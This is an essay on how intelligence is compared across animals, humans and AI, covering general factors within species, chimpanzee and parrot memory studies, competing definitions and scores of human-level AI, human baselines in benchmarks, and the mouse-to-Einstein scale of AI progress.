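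Small samples make this worse, because chance correlations alone among 20 animals will usually lift the share of variation that one factor accounts for well above 20%. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* found that one factor accounted for 36% of the variation among pheasants. It also mentions three earlier studies that each reported 15 correlations. In those studies, 8, 6 and 12 of the 15 were below .25.

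But weak correlations can also come from poor tests, as they can in infants. If half of the variation in each test were random error, a true correlation of .37 would appear as .185. Many animal tests consist of a few trials on one day, so that much error is plausible.

Results vary between species. Flaim and Blaisdell found evidence of a general factor in pigeons, and cite similar findings in mice and some other birds. In *General Intelligence in Another Primate*, Banerjee, Chabris and colleagues (2009) found one in cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, but it accounted for only a small part of the variation on each task. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* identified a common factor in dogs but does not call it g, pending further tests of what it measures. *A Modular Mind?* reports that a single factor was not enough to account for the differences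 among Herrmann's chimpanzees.

Researchers can still give each animal a single score. *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)*, for instance, averages each chimpanzee's results on 13 tasks. Researchers can calculate such an average for any set of tasks, so it is not evidence that the tasks measure one ability.

### A factor within a species is not a ranking of species

Even if every species had a strong general factor (g), that would not establish which species are more intelligent. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that g also does not measure how general any one individual's abilities are. In a hypothetical example, four members of each of four species take a test of tool use and a test of memory. Each pair of numbers gives one animal's tool-use score, then its memory score.

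| Species | Scores of its four members | Correlation within the species | Average scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 12), (4, 14), (6, 16), (8, 18) | 1 | 5 and 15 |
| B | (12, 2), (14, 4), (16, 6), (18, 8) | 1 | 15 and 5 |
| C | (4, 4), (4, 6), (6, 4), (6, 6) | 0 | 5 and 5 |
| D | (14, 14), (14, 16), (16, 14), (16, 16) | 0 | 15 and 15 |

Species A and B each have a perfect general factor, since within each species the animal that is best at one test is always best at the other. But A is better at memory and B at tools, so neither species is more intelligent overall. Across all eight animals, the correlation between the tests is −.67.

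Species C and D have no general factor. How well a member of D uses tools does not predict how its memory compares with that of other members of D. Yet every member of D beats every member of C on both tests, so the correlation between the tests in a mixed group would be .96. A researcher who tested only mixed groups would find a strong general factor, even though neither species has one.

Evidence about how abilities vary among individuals of one species does not show how they vary between species, or the reverse. Burkart and colleagues drew on both kinds of evidence, including studies in which primate species that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others. The success of IQ tests at ranking people is not evidence that crows, people and computer programs can all be placed on one scale.

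### Animals that match or beat adult humans

Ayumu, a young chimpanzee at Kyoto University, is the most famous animal to outscore people on a memory test. Inoue and Matsuzawa describe the experiment in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees*. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared at scattered places on a touchscreen for as little as 210 milliseconds, too short to look around the screen. White squares then covered them, and the participant had to touch the squares in numerical order. Ayumu got about 79% of the trials right at 210 milliseconds, almost as many as at 650. Nine university students did worse as the exposure got shorter, and Ayumu clearly beat them at 430 and 210 milliseconds.

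Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than adult humans. But Ayumu, one of the chimpanzees, had learned the order of the numerals from the age of four and had then practised a slower version of the memory task. In the experiment, the chimpanzees had 500 trials at each exposure time, while each student in the comparison group had 50. In *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (2009), Silberberg and Kearns trained two people on the task, and both reached Ayumu's level. Collins reports in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that Cook and Wilson later trained two students to do better than Ayumu.

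The students' low scores thus reflected performance rather than competence, since people can do the task but few have any reason to practise it. Ayumu was also the best of the chimpanzees, and his mother, Ai, scored below the students' average. The experiment shows that at least one chimpanzee can take in five numerals at a glance, but not that chimpanzees as a species have better memories than people. The results from two trained people don't show that the species are equal either. Matsuzawa later reported chimpanzees getting 80% right with eight numerals, a harder test than the one on which Silberberg and Kearns matched Ayumu.

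Chimpanzees do worse on other memory tests. Read and colleagues estimate that they can keep two things in working memory, give or take one, compared with a traditional figure of about seven for adult humans. The human age that chimpanzees are matched to depends on the test, as it does for AI systems. Read and colleagues compare them with four- or five-year-old children, while Völter, quoted in Seed Lab's *New study on chimpanzee working memory*, compares them with seven-year-olds on a task that needed little training.

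A grey parrot called Griffin is a better example of an animal matching people under similar conditions. *Age and Species Comparisons of Visual Mental Manipulation Ability* (Pailian, Carey and colleagues, 2020) compared Griffin with 21 adults and 21 children aged six to eight on a version of the shell game. An experimenter showed two to four coloured pompoms, covered them with cups and swapped pairs of cups up to four times. The participant then saw a colour and had to choose the cup hiding the pompom of that colour. Griffin's only training on the task was watching people play three rounds.

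Griffin, a parrot, matched or beat human adults on 12 of the 14 combinations of hidden pompoms and swaps, falling behind only with four pompoms and three or four swaps. The adults had to repeat two digits aloud as they watched, which kept them from reciting the colours to themselves. Griffin knew the English names of colours and may have been able to do something like that. Griffin had also spent years in other experiments, and results from one bird cannot establish what most parrots can do. The result does show that a bird's brain can keep track of several hidden, moving objects about as well as an adult human's, but not whether Griffin would do as well at any other kind of reasoning.

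### One kind of intelligence or many?

Bräuer and colleagues argue that there is no "one cognition" that species have more or less of. Abilities evolve to meet particular needs, often independently, and researchers tend to overrate those that resemble our own. Dogs are exceptionally good at communicating with people but cooperate poorly with other dogs, and wolves are better than dogs at using physical clues to find food. New Caledonian crows make elaborate tools but don't seem especially good at learning from one another. Clark's nutcrackers, birds that store food for the winter, can remember more than 100 hiding places for months.

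Animals can do better than people because they approach a problem in a simpler way. In the Monty Hall problem, a prize is behind one of three doors. The player picks a door, the host opens another that has no prize, and the player may then switch. Switching wins two times in three. Pigeons that played a version of the game many times learned to switch almost always, though this does not mean that they understood the probabilities. People tended to switch only about two thirds of the time, which is how often switching wins. Switching at that rate wins only five times in nine. Bräuer and colleagues suggest that people keep looking for a rule that will work every time.

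Even close relatives can differ in this way. In *Differences in the Cognitive Skills of Bonobos and Chimpanzees*, chimpanzees did better on tasks about physical causes and bonobos did better on social tasks. Test results also don't follow a simple order from monkeys to apes. Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) gave Herrmann's tasks to macaques and baboons, which scored largely similarly to apes (*Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*). *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports similar results for ravens. Either these animals are closer in ability than people had assumed, or the tasks are too coarse to separate them.

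Other researchers think some species are still more flexible overall, or better at coping with many kinds of new problem. Forss, Willems and colleagues (2016) offer some of the best evidence in *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species*. Sumatran orangutans are more sociable in the wild than Bornean ones. In zoos, where both species live in similar conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems, more cautious and better at restraining themselves. This fits the prediction that species with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at learning alone. But a cautious animal may do better on a puzzle without being a better learner, and the study compares only two closely related species.

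The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Bräuer and colleagues object to assuming that abilities go together in other animals in the same way as in people, but they do not deny that abilities can go together. They also acknowledge that New Caledonian crows have beaten carrion crows on physical problems other than tool use, which is slight evidence for broader ability. Someone who thinks that ravens are more flexible than pigeons can still accept that pigeons are better at finding their way home.

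Researchers still disagree about how far flexibility extends, and the answer depends heavily on which tasks they choose. A set of tests that mostly uses hidden food and moving cups will favour animals that handle objects as we do. If half of the tests measured memory for where seeds were buried the previous autumn, nutcrackers would outscore most people.

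## Which humans set the standard for "human-level" AI?

Some definitions of AGI refer to typical adults, some to well-educated ones, and some to everything that any human mind can do. A system could meet one of these standards and fall far short of another.

### The people in the definitions

The earliest definitions of AGI did not specify a particular kind of person as the standard. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Mark Gubrud first used the term in 1997 for systems that rival or surpass the human brain and could replace human intelligence in almost any operation. Shane Legg independently suggested it in 2001 as the title of a book. The book, published in 2007, required an AGI to solve varied problems and learn to solve ones unknown to it when it was built, but did not require it to reach a human level.

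OpenAI's charter (2018) defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. No single person outperforms accountants, nurses and programmers at all of their jobs, so the comparison is with the whole workforce. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks, Song and colleagues call this kind of standard "economy-level" rather than human-level. They also mention reports that OpenAI and Microsoft considered defining AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profit, which involves no comparison with a human mind. The paper's own standard is the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult.

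As *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) explains, DeepMind's *Levels of AGI* (2023) distinguishes how well a system does a task (depth) from how many kinds of task it can do (breadth). The DeepMind paper measures depth in percentiles of skilled adults. A "Competent" AGI reaches at least the 50th percentile on a wide range of non-physical tasks, an "Expert" one the 90th and a "Virtuoso" one the 99th. "Skilled" refers to people who have the skill in question, so the paper compares a system's written English only with that of adults who can read and write English.

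Burnell and other DeepMind researchers later proposed testing AI systems on ten faculties, including perception, memory, learning, reasoning and social cognition. They would compare each system with a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because many real-world tasks need abilities that fully develop only in adulthood and usually improve with schooling.

Two of DeepMind's founders have also defined AGI. Legg's "minimal AGI" can do the kinds of cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Demis Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Taken literally, that includes abilities that only a few people have.

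Nobody has tested infants, apes or unschooled adults against these definitions, so the answers below are judgements.

| Definition | Standard | Infant | Unschooled adult | One expert | Ape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Better than people at most paid work | No | No | No | No |
| *Levels of AGI*, "Competent" | Median skilled adult on a wide range of tasks | No | No | Unlikely | No |
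| Hendrycks and colleagues | Well-educated adult on ten abilities | No | No | Sometimes | No |
| Burnell and colleagues, median profile | Above the median adult with secondary education in ten faculties | No | Unlikely | Sometimes | No |
| Legg's minimal AGI | What people can typically do | No | Probably | Probably | No |
| Hassabis | Full range of human abilities | No | No | No | No |

Neither an infant nor an ape meets any of the definitions of human-level AI, although most infants will be able to do what people typically do within about twenty years and no ape will. The definitions don't capture this difference because they mainly compare abilities already attained. Some include learning, but only as one ability among several.

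An adult who never went to school may run a farm, bargain in three languages and settle disputes between neighbours. This farmer would fail most of the definitions, usually because they require reading and mathematics, yet few people would say the farmer lacks general intelligence. The definitions are therefore stricter than the ordinary meaning of "general intelligence", and a machine's failure to meet one of them does not show that it lacks general intelligence.

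Even the median is a demanding standard, because few people reach it in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues describe a system that scores below the median in one or more of their ten faculties as having "significant cognitive weaknesses". If people's scores in the ten faculties were uncorrelated, only 1 person in 1,024 would be above the median in all of them. If scores followed a bell curve and every pair of faculties correlated at .5, the proportion would be 1 in 11, and about 91% of the human sample would then have such weaknesses too. Burnell and colleagues do not define AGI by the median profile, but such a definition would require more than most educated adults can do.

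Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in every faculty matches the abilities of at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately. By the same calculation, a system only just above the median in all ten faculties would match about 1 person in 11 in all of them, because most people are well above the median in something.

In *Metrics and Targets for a Grand Challenge Project*, the philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman recommends aiming for many of the abilities of a child between two and five, rather than those of a newborn or an adult. A child of four or five can still join almost any human culture, which suggests that children have very general ways of learning. Sloman would test a robot with hundreds of short scenarios. In one, it builds a ladder to reach a box, finds that the rungs are loose, refuses to climb and explains why. A language model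 could give the explanation today, but the scenario also requires the robot to build the ladder and notice the loose rungs.

### Hendrycks and colleagues' score

The definition based on a well-educated adult comes with a score out of 100. The score uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from correlations between people's results on many tests. The theory divides general intelligence into broad abilities, such as reasoning and memory, and divides those into narrower ones. Hendrycks and colleagues chose ten broad abilities and made each worth 10 points.

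| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Describe the end of the Cold War | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that fits several constraints | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
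| Long-term memory storage | Recall an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Count the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two invented words rhyme | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Find the largest of several numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points more than GPT-4, but a third of that gain came from sight and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored nothing. The totals also don't show that both models scored zero for storing long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system with a score of 90 and no long-term memory would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. They acknowledge that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) considers ways of combining the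 scores that penalise unevenness, on the grounds that people with an extreme deficiency in one area usually struggle in daily life. With a geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the ten scores multiplied together, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total from 57 to 0.

The thresholds for awarding points matter too. GPT-4 received none of the 2 points for theory of mind, although it had done well on many of the tests given by Kosinski and by Strachan's team. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, and they expect different graders to give somewhat different scores.

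It is also unclear who would score 100. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that "well-educated adult" means a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested, not anyone with a college degree. The test covers art history, calculus, rhythm and reaction time, so many professors would score below 100. A deaf historian would lose most or all of the points for hearing without being any less well educated. Burnell and colleagues cite this framework among earlier efforts that lack robust comparisons with human performance. "Well-educated adult" is therefore closer to a list of abilities than to a group of people that anyone has sampled.

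The two groups also disagree about tools. Hendrycks and colleagues regard web search and very long prompts as workarounds that can hide a poor memory. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, though they admit this is like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. An assistant that keeps notes on its users could therefore score zero for memory under the first approach but do well under the second.

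*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the 2025 systems fail the well-educated adult standard because the standard requires parity on every ability, not just a high average. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on their website, so the score of 57 is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Has human-level AI already arrived?

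A few months after that score appeared, the *Nature* article *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026) answered yes, arguing that current language models have general intelligence by reasonable standards. For general intelligence, the four researchers, from philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, required breadth (abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in those areas).

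They propose no decisive test. Johnson, who reported on the article for the University of California San Diego, describes three tiers of increasingly demanding evidence:

| Tier | Evidence | Met by early 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test level | Basic literacy and adequate conversation | Yes |
| Expert | Olympiad gold medals, PhD-level problems in several fields, competent creative and practical reasoning | Yes |
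| Superhuman | Revolutionary scientific discoveries | Not claimed |

Johnson supports the lowest tier with a study in which judges thought GPT-4.5 was human 73% of the time, more often than they thought the actual humans were. Chen and colleagues do not require the top tier for general intelligence, since few people would reach it. Nine months after they wrote, Claude helped to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a stronger candidate for that tier than anything available to them.

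Chen and colleagues base much of their argument on differences between people. They point to people who have general intelligence despite limitations similar to those of machines. No individual can do every cognitive task, so they argue that a machine does not need to either. People have false memories and biases, so a model that sometimes invents facts may still be intelligent. The physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so intelligence does not require control of a body.

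This is a good reply to the claim that a single limitation rules out general intelligence, but it is less convincing as a defence of all the limitations together. Hawking could barely move, some people cannot form new memories, and others cannot recognise objects by sight, but someone with all three problems might not be as capable as someone with only one. A model might combine gaps that never occur together in a person. Chen and colleagues need the model's strengths to outweigh the whole combination. That is plausible for a system that does well in so many fields, but excusing the gaps one at a time does not establish it.

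### Objections

Some critics think that Chen and colleagues change their definition. They start from the informal idea of a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. In the Daily Nous discussion *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story notes that they later dismiss the demand for a body as biased towards humans, although their own definition refers to humans. If controlling a body is one of the cognitive tasks that people do, a system without a body fails at some of them. Will Conner finds a similar shift in their examples. People would probably call an alien that communicated only by radio intelligent, but that does not show that they would call it *generally* intelligent. Both objections can be met by restricting the claim to tasks that do not need a body, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, which makes it narrower but still substantial.

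Conner also suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals and pursuing them as circumstances change. Chen and colleagues reply that an oracle that answered every question correctly, but only when asked, would still be intelligent. They disagree partly about what "intelligence" means. Someone who wants to know whether AI can run a company unsupervised would do better to ask directly whether it can form and pursue goals than whether it counts as AGI.

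Other objections concern how the models produce their answers. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argues that an enormous look-up table could in principle give the right reply to anything a person typed, but nobody would call the table intelligent. We infer that other people are intelligent partly because we know they are people, with brains like ours. Maudlin compares this to judging fruit in a shop, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, unless we know that a factory has been making convincing imitations.

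Maudlin's example shows that correct answers do not guarantee intelligence, but not that language models lack it, since they aren't look-up tables and can answer questions that nobody has asked before. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and argues that we already have a sufficient explanation of what language models do, because engineers built them to predict text. On this view, only behaviour that the known mechanism could not fully explain would be evidence of AGI. That standard seems too strict, because people would still be intelligent even if neuroscientists one day explained all human behaviour by the workings of the brain.

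Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, also distinguish behaviour from the process behind it, but they give evidence that the difference has consequences. When people and language models rated the reliability of news sources, their final ratings often agreed, so a test that scored only those ratings would have missed a difference in how they handled thin or mixed evidence. In those cases, people often lowered their confidence or withheld judgement, while the models tended to answer confidently.

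More broadly, they complain that success on benchmarks has replaced the flexibility that AGI originally meant. Developers can train models on material that resembles the tests, and performance may then drop when conditions change slightly. Gary Marcus, one of the three, also helped to write the well-educated adult definition, which the models of 2025 clearly did not meet. Part of the argument is weaker now than when they made it. The three discounted AI's mathematical results as rapid recombination of existing techniques, applied to problems that were sometimes unsolved only because they were obscure. That explanation does not fit the Riemann hypothesis, which was well known. Their points about reliability and confidence do not depend on that example.

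Elisa Freschi, another philosopher in the Daily Nous discussion, raises the most important objection here, which is that children learn a language from far less data than a language model needs. Chen and colleagues had anticipated this objection and replied that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays just as well as one who took one year.

The reply works if general intelligence means attained ability, because the two masters play equally well, but not if it means learning capacity, because the faster learner would probably also master a new game sooner. The article's conclusion is about attained ability, and its evidence supports that kind of claim. By 2026, language models could do intellectual work across about as many fields as an educated adult, and often at a higher level, though they had gaps in vision that such an adult does not have. This does not establish whether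 they learn as well as people do.

This also explains how Chen and colleagues could announce that AGI had arrived while Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of 57 out of 100. Hendrycks's group requires every ability on its list, whereas Chen's requires many strong abilities but no particular one. *Turing cycles*, a philosopher's blog post about the article by Chen and colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of abilities and concludes that the answer to the question in the article's title may be yes in one sense and no in another.

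### How researchers measure human performance

Even when a definition is clear about which humans it means, researchers still have to find and test such people. They call the result a human baseline. Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in AI research in 2025. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) summarises the common problems that review found as small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, different questions for people and models, and no estimate of uncertainty.

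Whether an AI outscores humans can depend on which humans are tested. Romero and colleagues observe that AI researchers often test graduate students, collaborators or online workers, who are not typical of humanity. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, experts average about 70%, and the best models in Romero and colleagues' comparison scored 85% to 88%. But the experts answered questions in their own fields. A chemist who also had to answer the physics and biology questions would probably score well below 70%, so the expert average reflects the performance of a panel of specialists more than that of any one person.

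The human score also depends on how people's answers are combined. In *FlowBench*, the test of where objects stand after a movement, people were right on 87.2% of questions about relations between objects, such as which of two was closer, and did worse on questions about distance. But when two people answered the same question, at least one of them was right 91% of the time. A tester who counted a question as solved if either person got it right could report a much higher "human" score from the same answers.

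Effort and practice can also raise or lower the baseline. People in *FlowBench* scored 84% when the movement left the correct answer unchanged and 68.5% when it changed it. On changed questions about which object was further away, they scored only 54%, and every wrong answer was the one that had been correct before the movement. Perhaps they could not imagine the new scene, or they answered from the original picture without trying to. Higher pay for correct answers might help show which, since someone paid a flat fee per question earns most by hurrying. Practice can make an even larger difference, as it did for the two people who trained until they matched the chimpanzee Ayumu.

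Untrained volunteers are a suitable baseline for what people do on their first attempt, and trained, well-paid participants are a suitable baseline for what people can do, but it is a mistake to report either simply as "human performance". *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use and how their test differed from the model's.

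Romero and colleagues would replace such samples with the population of the whole world. They rate each question by the proportion *p* of all living people who would answer it correctly:

level = −log(p) ÷ log(B)

If the base B is 10, a question that 1 person in 10 can answer is at level 1, and one that 1 in 1,000 can answer is at level 3. This makes tests of different abilities comparable, and Romero and colleagues found that current AI ranks higher in knowledge than in other abilities when compared with people. But no one has tested a representative sample of the world's population, so the team gives a language model the results of a real sample, along with facts about age, schooling and language, and asks it to estimate how everyone else would do. They checked the method by using subgroups' results to predict those of larger samples, and the best versions had small errors, though this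 check cannot confirm the estimates for people who have not been tested.

The world population also includes small children, who would fail nearly every written question. Counting them makes any question look harder and any model that answers it look more impressive. Including children is reasonable for a scale meant to cover all of humanity, but it doesn't help an employer comparing a model with adult applicants.

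### Questions that are easy for people

Some benchmarks use questions that require no expertise. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 questions that most people should find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. It consists of 136 original questions and three close variants of each. An original question qualified only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts, and if a failure by a leading AI system would seem absurd. Because the questions were selected for known weaknesses in AI models, they are not a representative sample of everyday questions.

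The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues then required a model to answer all four versions of a question correctly four times each, and the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. According to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026), GPT-6.2 Astra did best with 92.4%, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7% and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

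A model's score inevitably drops when it needs 16 correct answers in a row. GPT-6.2 Astra was right 97.8% of the time on single attempts. If its mistakes had fallen at random, it would have passed the stricter test on 0.978¹⁶, or about 70%, of the sets. It passed 92.4%, so its mistakes must have clustered in a few sets of questions. Visual perception errors made up 73% of the wrong answers across the models, and extra reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text.

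People made mistakes too. Faisal reports that at least three of four raters answered each original question correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The leading models scored higher, but the comparison is rough because they also answered the variants. The raters' 90.8% and the models' 85.8% don't show that people are more reliable, because only the models' figure requires 16 correct answers. If people's mistakes fell at random, someone who was right 90.8% of the time would pass the stricter test on only about 21% of the sets. People's mistakes probably cluster too, so the true figure is likely to be higher.

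*Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Kaggle, the platform hosting the exam, described AI as able to outperform people in one field while failing a task that a child could complete. A child may be able to answer the exam's question about counting mugs. But another question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, in order. A four-year-old who cannot read would probably fail it, and a farmer who never went to school might too.

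## Does a scale from mouse to Einstein predict how AI will improve?

If all minds lie on a single scale of intelligence, the scale can be used to predict how AI will improve. A machine should pass the mouse, then the chimpanzee, then the ordinary person and finally the genius, and the gaps between them should show how long each stage will take. The best-known chart of this kind puts ordinary people and Einstein so close together that a machine matching ordinary people should overtake Einstein almost at once.

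### Ladders before the chart

In *Mental Evolution in Animals* (1883), the biologist George Romanes ranked animals by matching them to human infants. He put birds level with babies of eight months, and apes and dogs level with babies of fifteen months. He placed each group by the most advanced faculty he believed it had, often based on anecdotes. He put dogs at fifteen months because he credited them with a vague sense of right and wrong, and that one age then represented all their other abilities and limits.

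In *Scala Naturae: Why There Is No Theory in Comparative Psychology* (1969), William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell objected to arranging living animals on an evolutionary ladder. Psychologists had been testing fish, rats, cats and monkeys and treating the results as successive stages in the evolution of intelligence. But monkeys did not evolve from cats, or cats from rats. Each living species is at the end of its own evolutionary branch. A researcher can still rank living animals by a measured trait, such as brain weight, but evolution did not follow that ranking, and engineers have even less reason to follow it.

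In *Robot* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec expected general-purpose robots with roughly the mental power of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a human by 2040. His scale had a defined unit, computer instructions per second. He estimated how much computing it would take to do the work of the retina, scaled that up by the size of each animal's nervous system, and found that each generation of robots would need about thirty times the computing power of the one before. His forecast therefore depended on computing power being the main difference between a lizard and a person.

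### The chart and its argument

In *My Childhood Role Model*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) contrasts two scales of intelligence, drawn as lines without units. The everyday scale runs from the "village idiot" to Einstein. On the second, a mouse and a chimpanzee come first, and the village idiot and Einstein are close together just beyond them. The line then continues far past Einstein, where machines might go.

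Nick Bostrom used a similar chart in *Superintelligence* (2014), and in a talk the following year he described how quickly he expected AI to move along it. *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?* (Haas, 2015) quotes the passage. Bostrom expects AI to need many years of hard work to reach the level of a mouse, many more to reach that of a chimpanzee, and more again to reach that of the village idiot. Then, "a few moments later, we are beyond Ed Witten", a leading physicist.

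Put together, the argument runs as follows:

1. All human brains have nearly the same design. Einstein's had a prefrontal cortex, a hippocampus and a cerebellum, like everyone else's.
2. The distance from the least able adult to Einstein is therefore tiny compared with the distance from a mouse to any human.
3. Engineers who improve an AI system have to cover these same distances.
4. AI will therefore take a long time to reach the least able adult and very little time to get from there to Einstein.

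The second step treats a difference between species as the same quantity as a difference between adults. A mouse and a person differ mainly in the brains they inherit. Einstein and a neighbour inherited slightly different brains, but differed far more in their education and in what they had spent years working on. Yudkowsky says explicitly that he means distance in brain design, and by that measure Einstein and the neighbour are surely close together. But the third step assumes that this distance is proportional to engineering effort, which nobody has shown.

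The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter saw the chart at a conference in 2006 and told Yudkowsky that Einstein should be far off to the right. Yudkowsky attributed the disagreement to a cultural gap, since he had grown up on science fiction about brains the size of planets. A simpler explanation is that they had different quantities in mind. If the line measured contributions to physics, most adults would be at zero with the mouse, and Einstein would be far to the right.

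*The range of human intelligence* distinguishes a level of performance from the effort needed to build a machine that reaches it. It was published by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, and Katja Grace has led much of the group's work on this question. The group points out that similar designs can perform very differently. Runners have almost identical bodies, but the worst are still far slower than the best. Variation in human intelligence also doesn't show how hard it is to improve intelligence. Harmful mutations enter the human population in every generation, so some people's brains will work less well than others' however difficult it would be to design a better brain. Similarly, breaking a random part of a machine usually makes it worse, but that doesn't mean adding a random part would make it better.

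### How long programs took to pass people

If the human range were narrow, programs should have crossed it quickly. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, found that in chess they had not, and AI Impacts later worked out dates for several tasks. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) starts with a 1957 program rated about 800, a beginner's level, on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. It stops in 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 and Garry Kasparov, the highest-rated human, stood at 2851. Grace (2020) did the same for Go in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, as did AI Impacts (2020) for English draughts and, in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020), for the fast-moving video game StarCraft. The exception to this slow progress is naming objects in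 photographs, described in AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

| Task | Start | Finish | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner, 1957 | Above the best human, 2006 | About 49 |
| Go | Beginner, before 1987 | Above the best human, 2017 | More than 30 |
| English draughts | Beginner | Above the best human | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | About 21 |
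| Backgammon | Beginner | Above the best human | About 20 |
| Naming objects in photographs | Untrained person, 2012 | Trained person, 2015 | 3 |

Chess programs also improved at about the same rate after passing the human champions as before. They gained about 2,100 Elo points in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 a year, and another 656 by July 2020, or 47 a year. The comparison is rough, because AI Impacts could not trace the source of the 1957 rating and the later ratings come from a list based on games between computers. Still, the record contains no evidence that the human range was so narrow that programs skipped past it, or that they slowed down at the top of it.

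In these figures, Grace's "human range" is a range of attained ability, whereas Yudkowsky's chart shows a range of brains. A chess beginner and a world champion differ mainly in practice, and the beginner may be a brilliant person who learned the rules last week. If everyone had studied chess seriously for ten years, the gap between the weakest and strongest players would have been smaller, and programs would have crossed it in less time.

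The photograph result also has a problem, because its human standards came from very few people. The "untrained" standard came from five volunteers (the researchers and some of their friends), who were right between 74% and 89% of the time. The "trained" standard was the score of the better of two people who had practised on a few hundred pictures. Programs took only three years to get from the untrained standard to the trained one, after more than 14 years below both.

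Grace did not conclude that general AI would be slow, because most of the examples are board games, and better hardware may explain much of the progress in them. Doubling the hardware adds only 30 to 60 Elo points to a chess program. Grace also estimated, very roughly, what doubling a human brain would add. Brain size has a standard deviation of about 10%, so a doubling is about 7 standard deviations on a logarithmic scale. Brain size correlates with intelligence at about one third, so the doubling would add about 2 standard deviations of intelligence, which one author guessed is worth 300 Elo points. If AI worked more like a brain, it might cross the range much faster than chess programs did. The estimate extends a weak correlation among ordinary brains to a brain twice the normal size, so it shows only that general AI might not progress as chess programs did.

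### Alexander's explanations

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander at first accepted Yudkowsky's argument and used Go to support it. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old only because it started with an 11-stone advantage, and as of September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game. Six months later one beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. Alexander changed his mind after seeing Grace's longer record. In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, Alexander (2017) tries to explain how programs can take decades to get from the level of the worst players to that of the best when human brains are so alike.

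Alexander begins with Grace's point about mutations, which explains why people vary. But it leaves the original puzzle unsolved, because the gap between a mouse and an average person still looks far larger than the gap between an average person and Einstein.

Perhaps, then, people use very little of their brains' power on a game like chess. Alexander imagines a girl with an expensive gaming computer that her parents have locked so that it runs only Minecraft. She needs a calculator, so she builds one out of blocks inside the game, and it does a couple of operations a second. A brain that evolved for moving through trees might play chess in the same roundabout way. The worst players would then be about as bad as possible, and the best would have found a way to use more of their brains' power. But driving relies on sight and movement, which brains evolved to handle, and in 2017 it seemed to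 Alexander that self-driving cars had been stuck for some time between the worst human drivers and the best.

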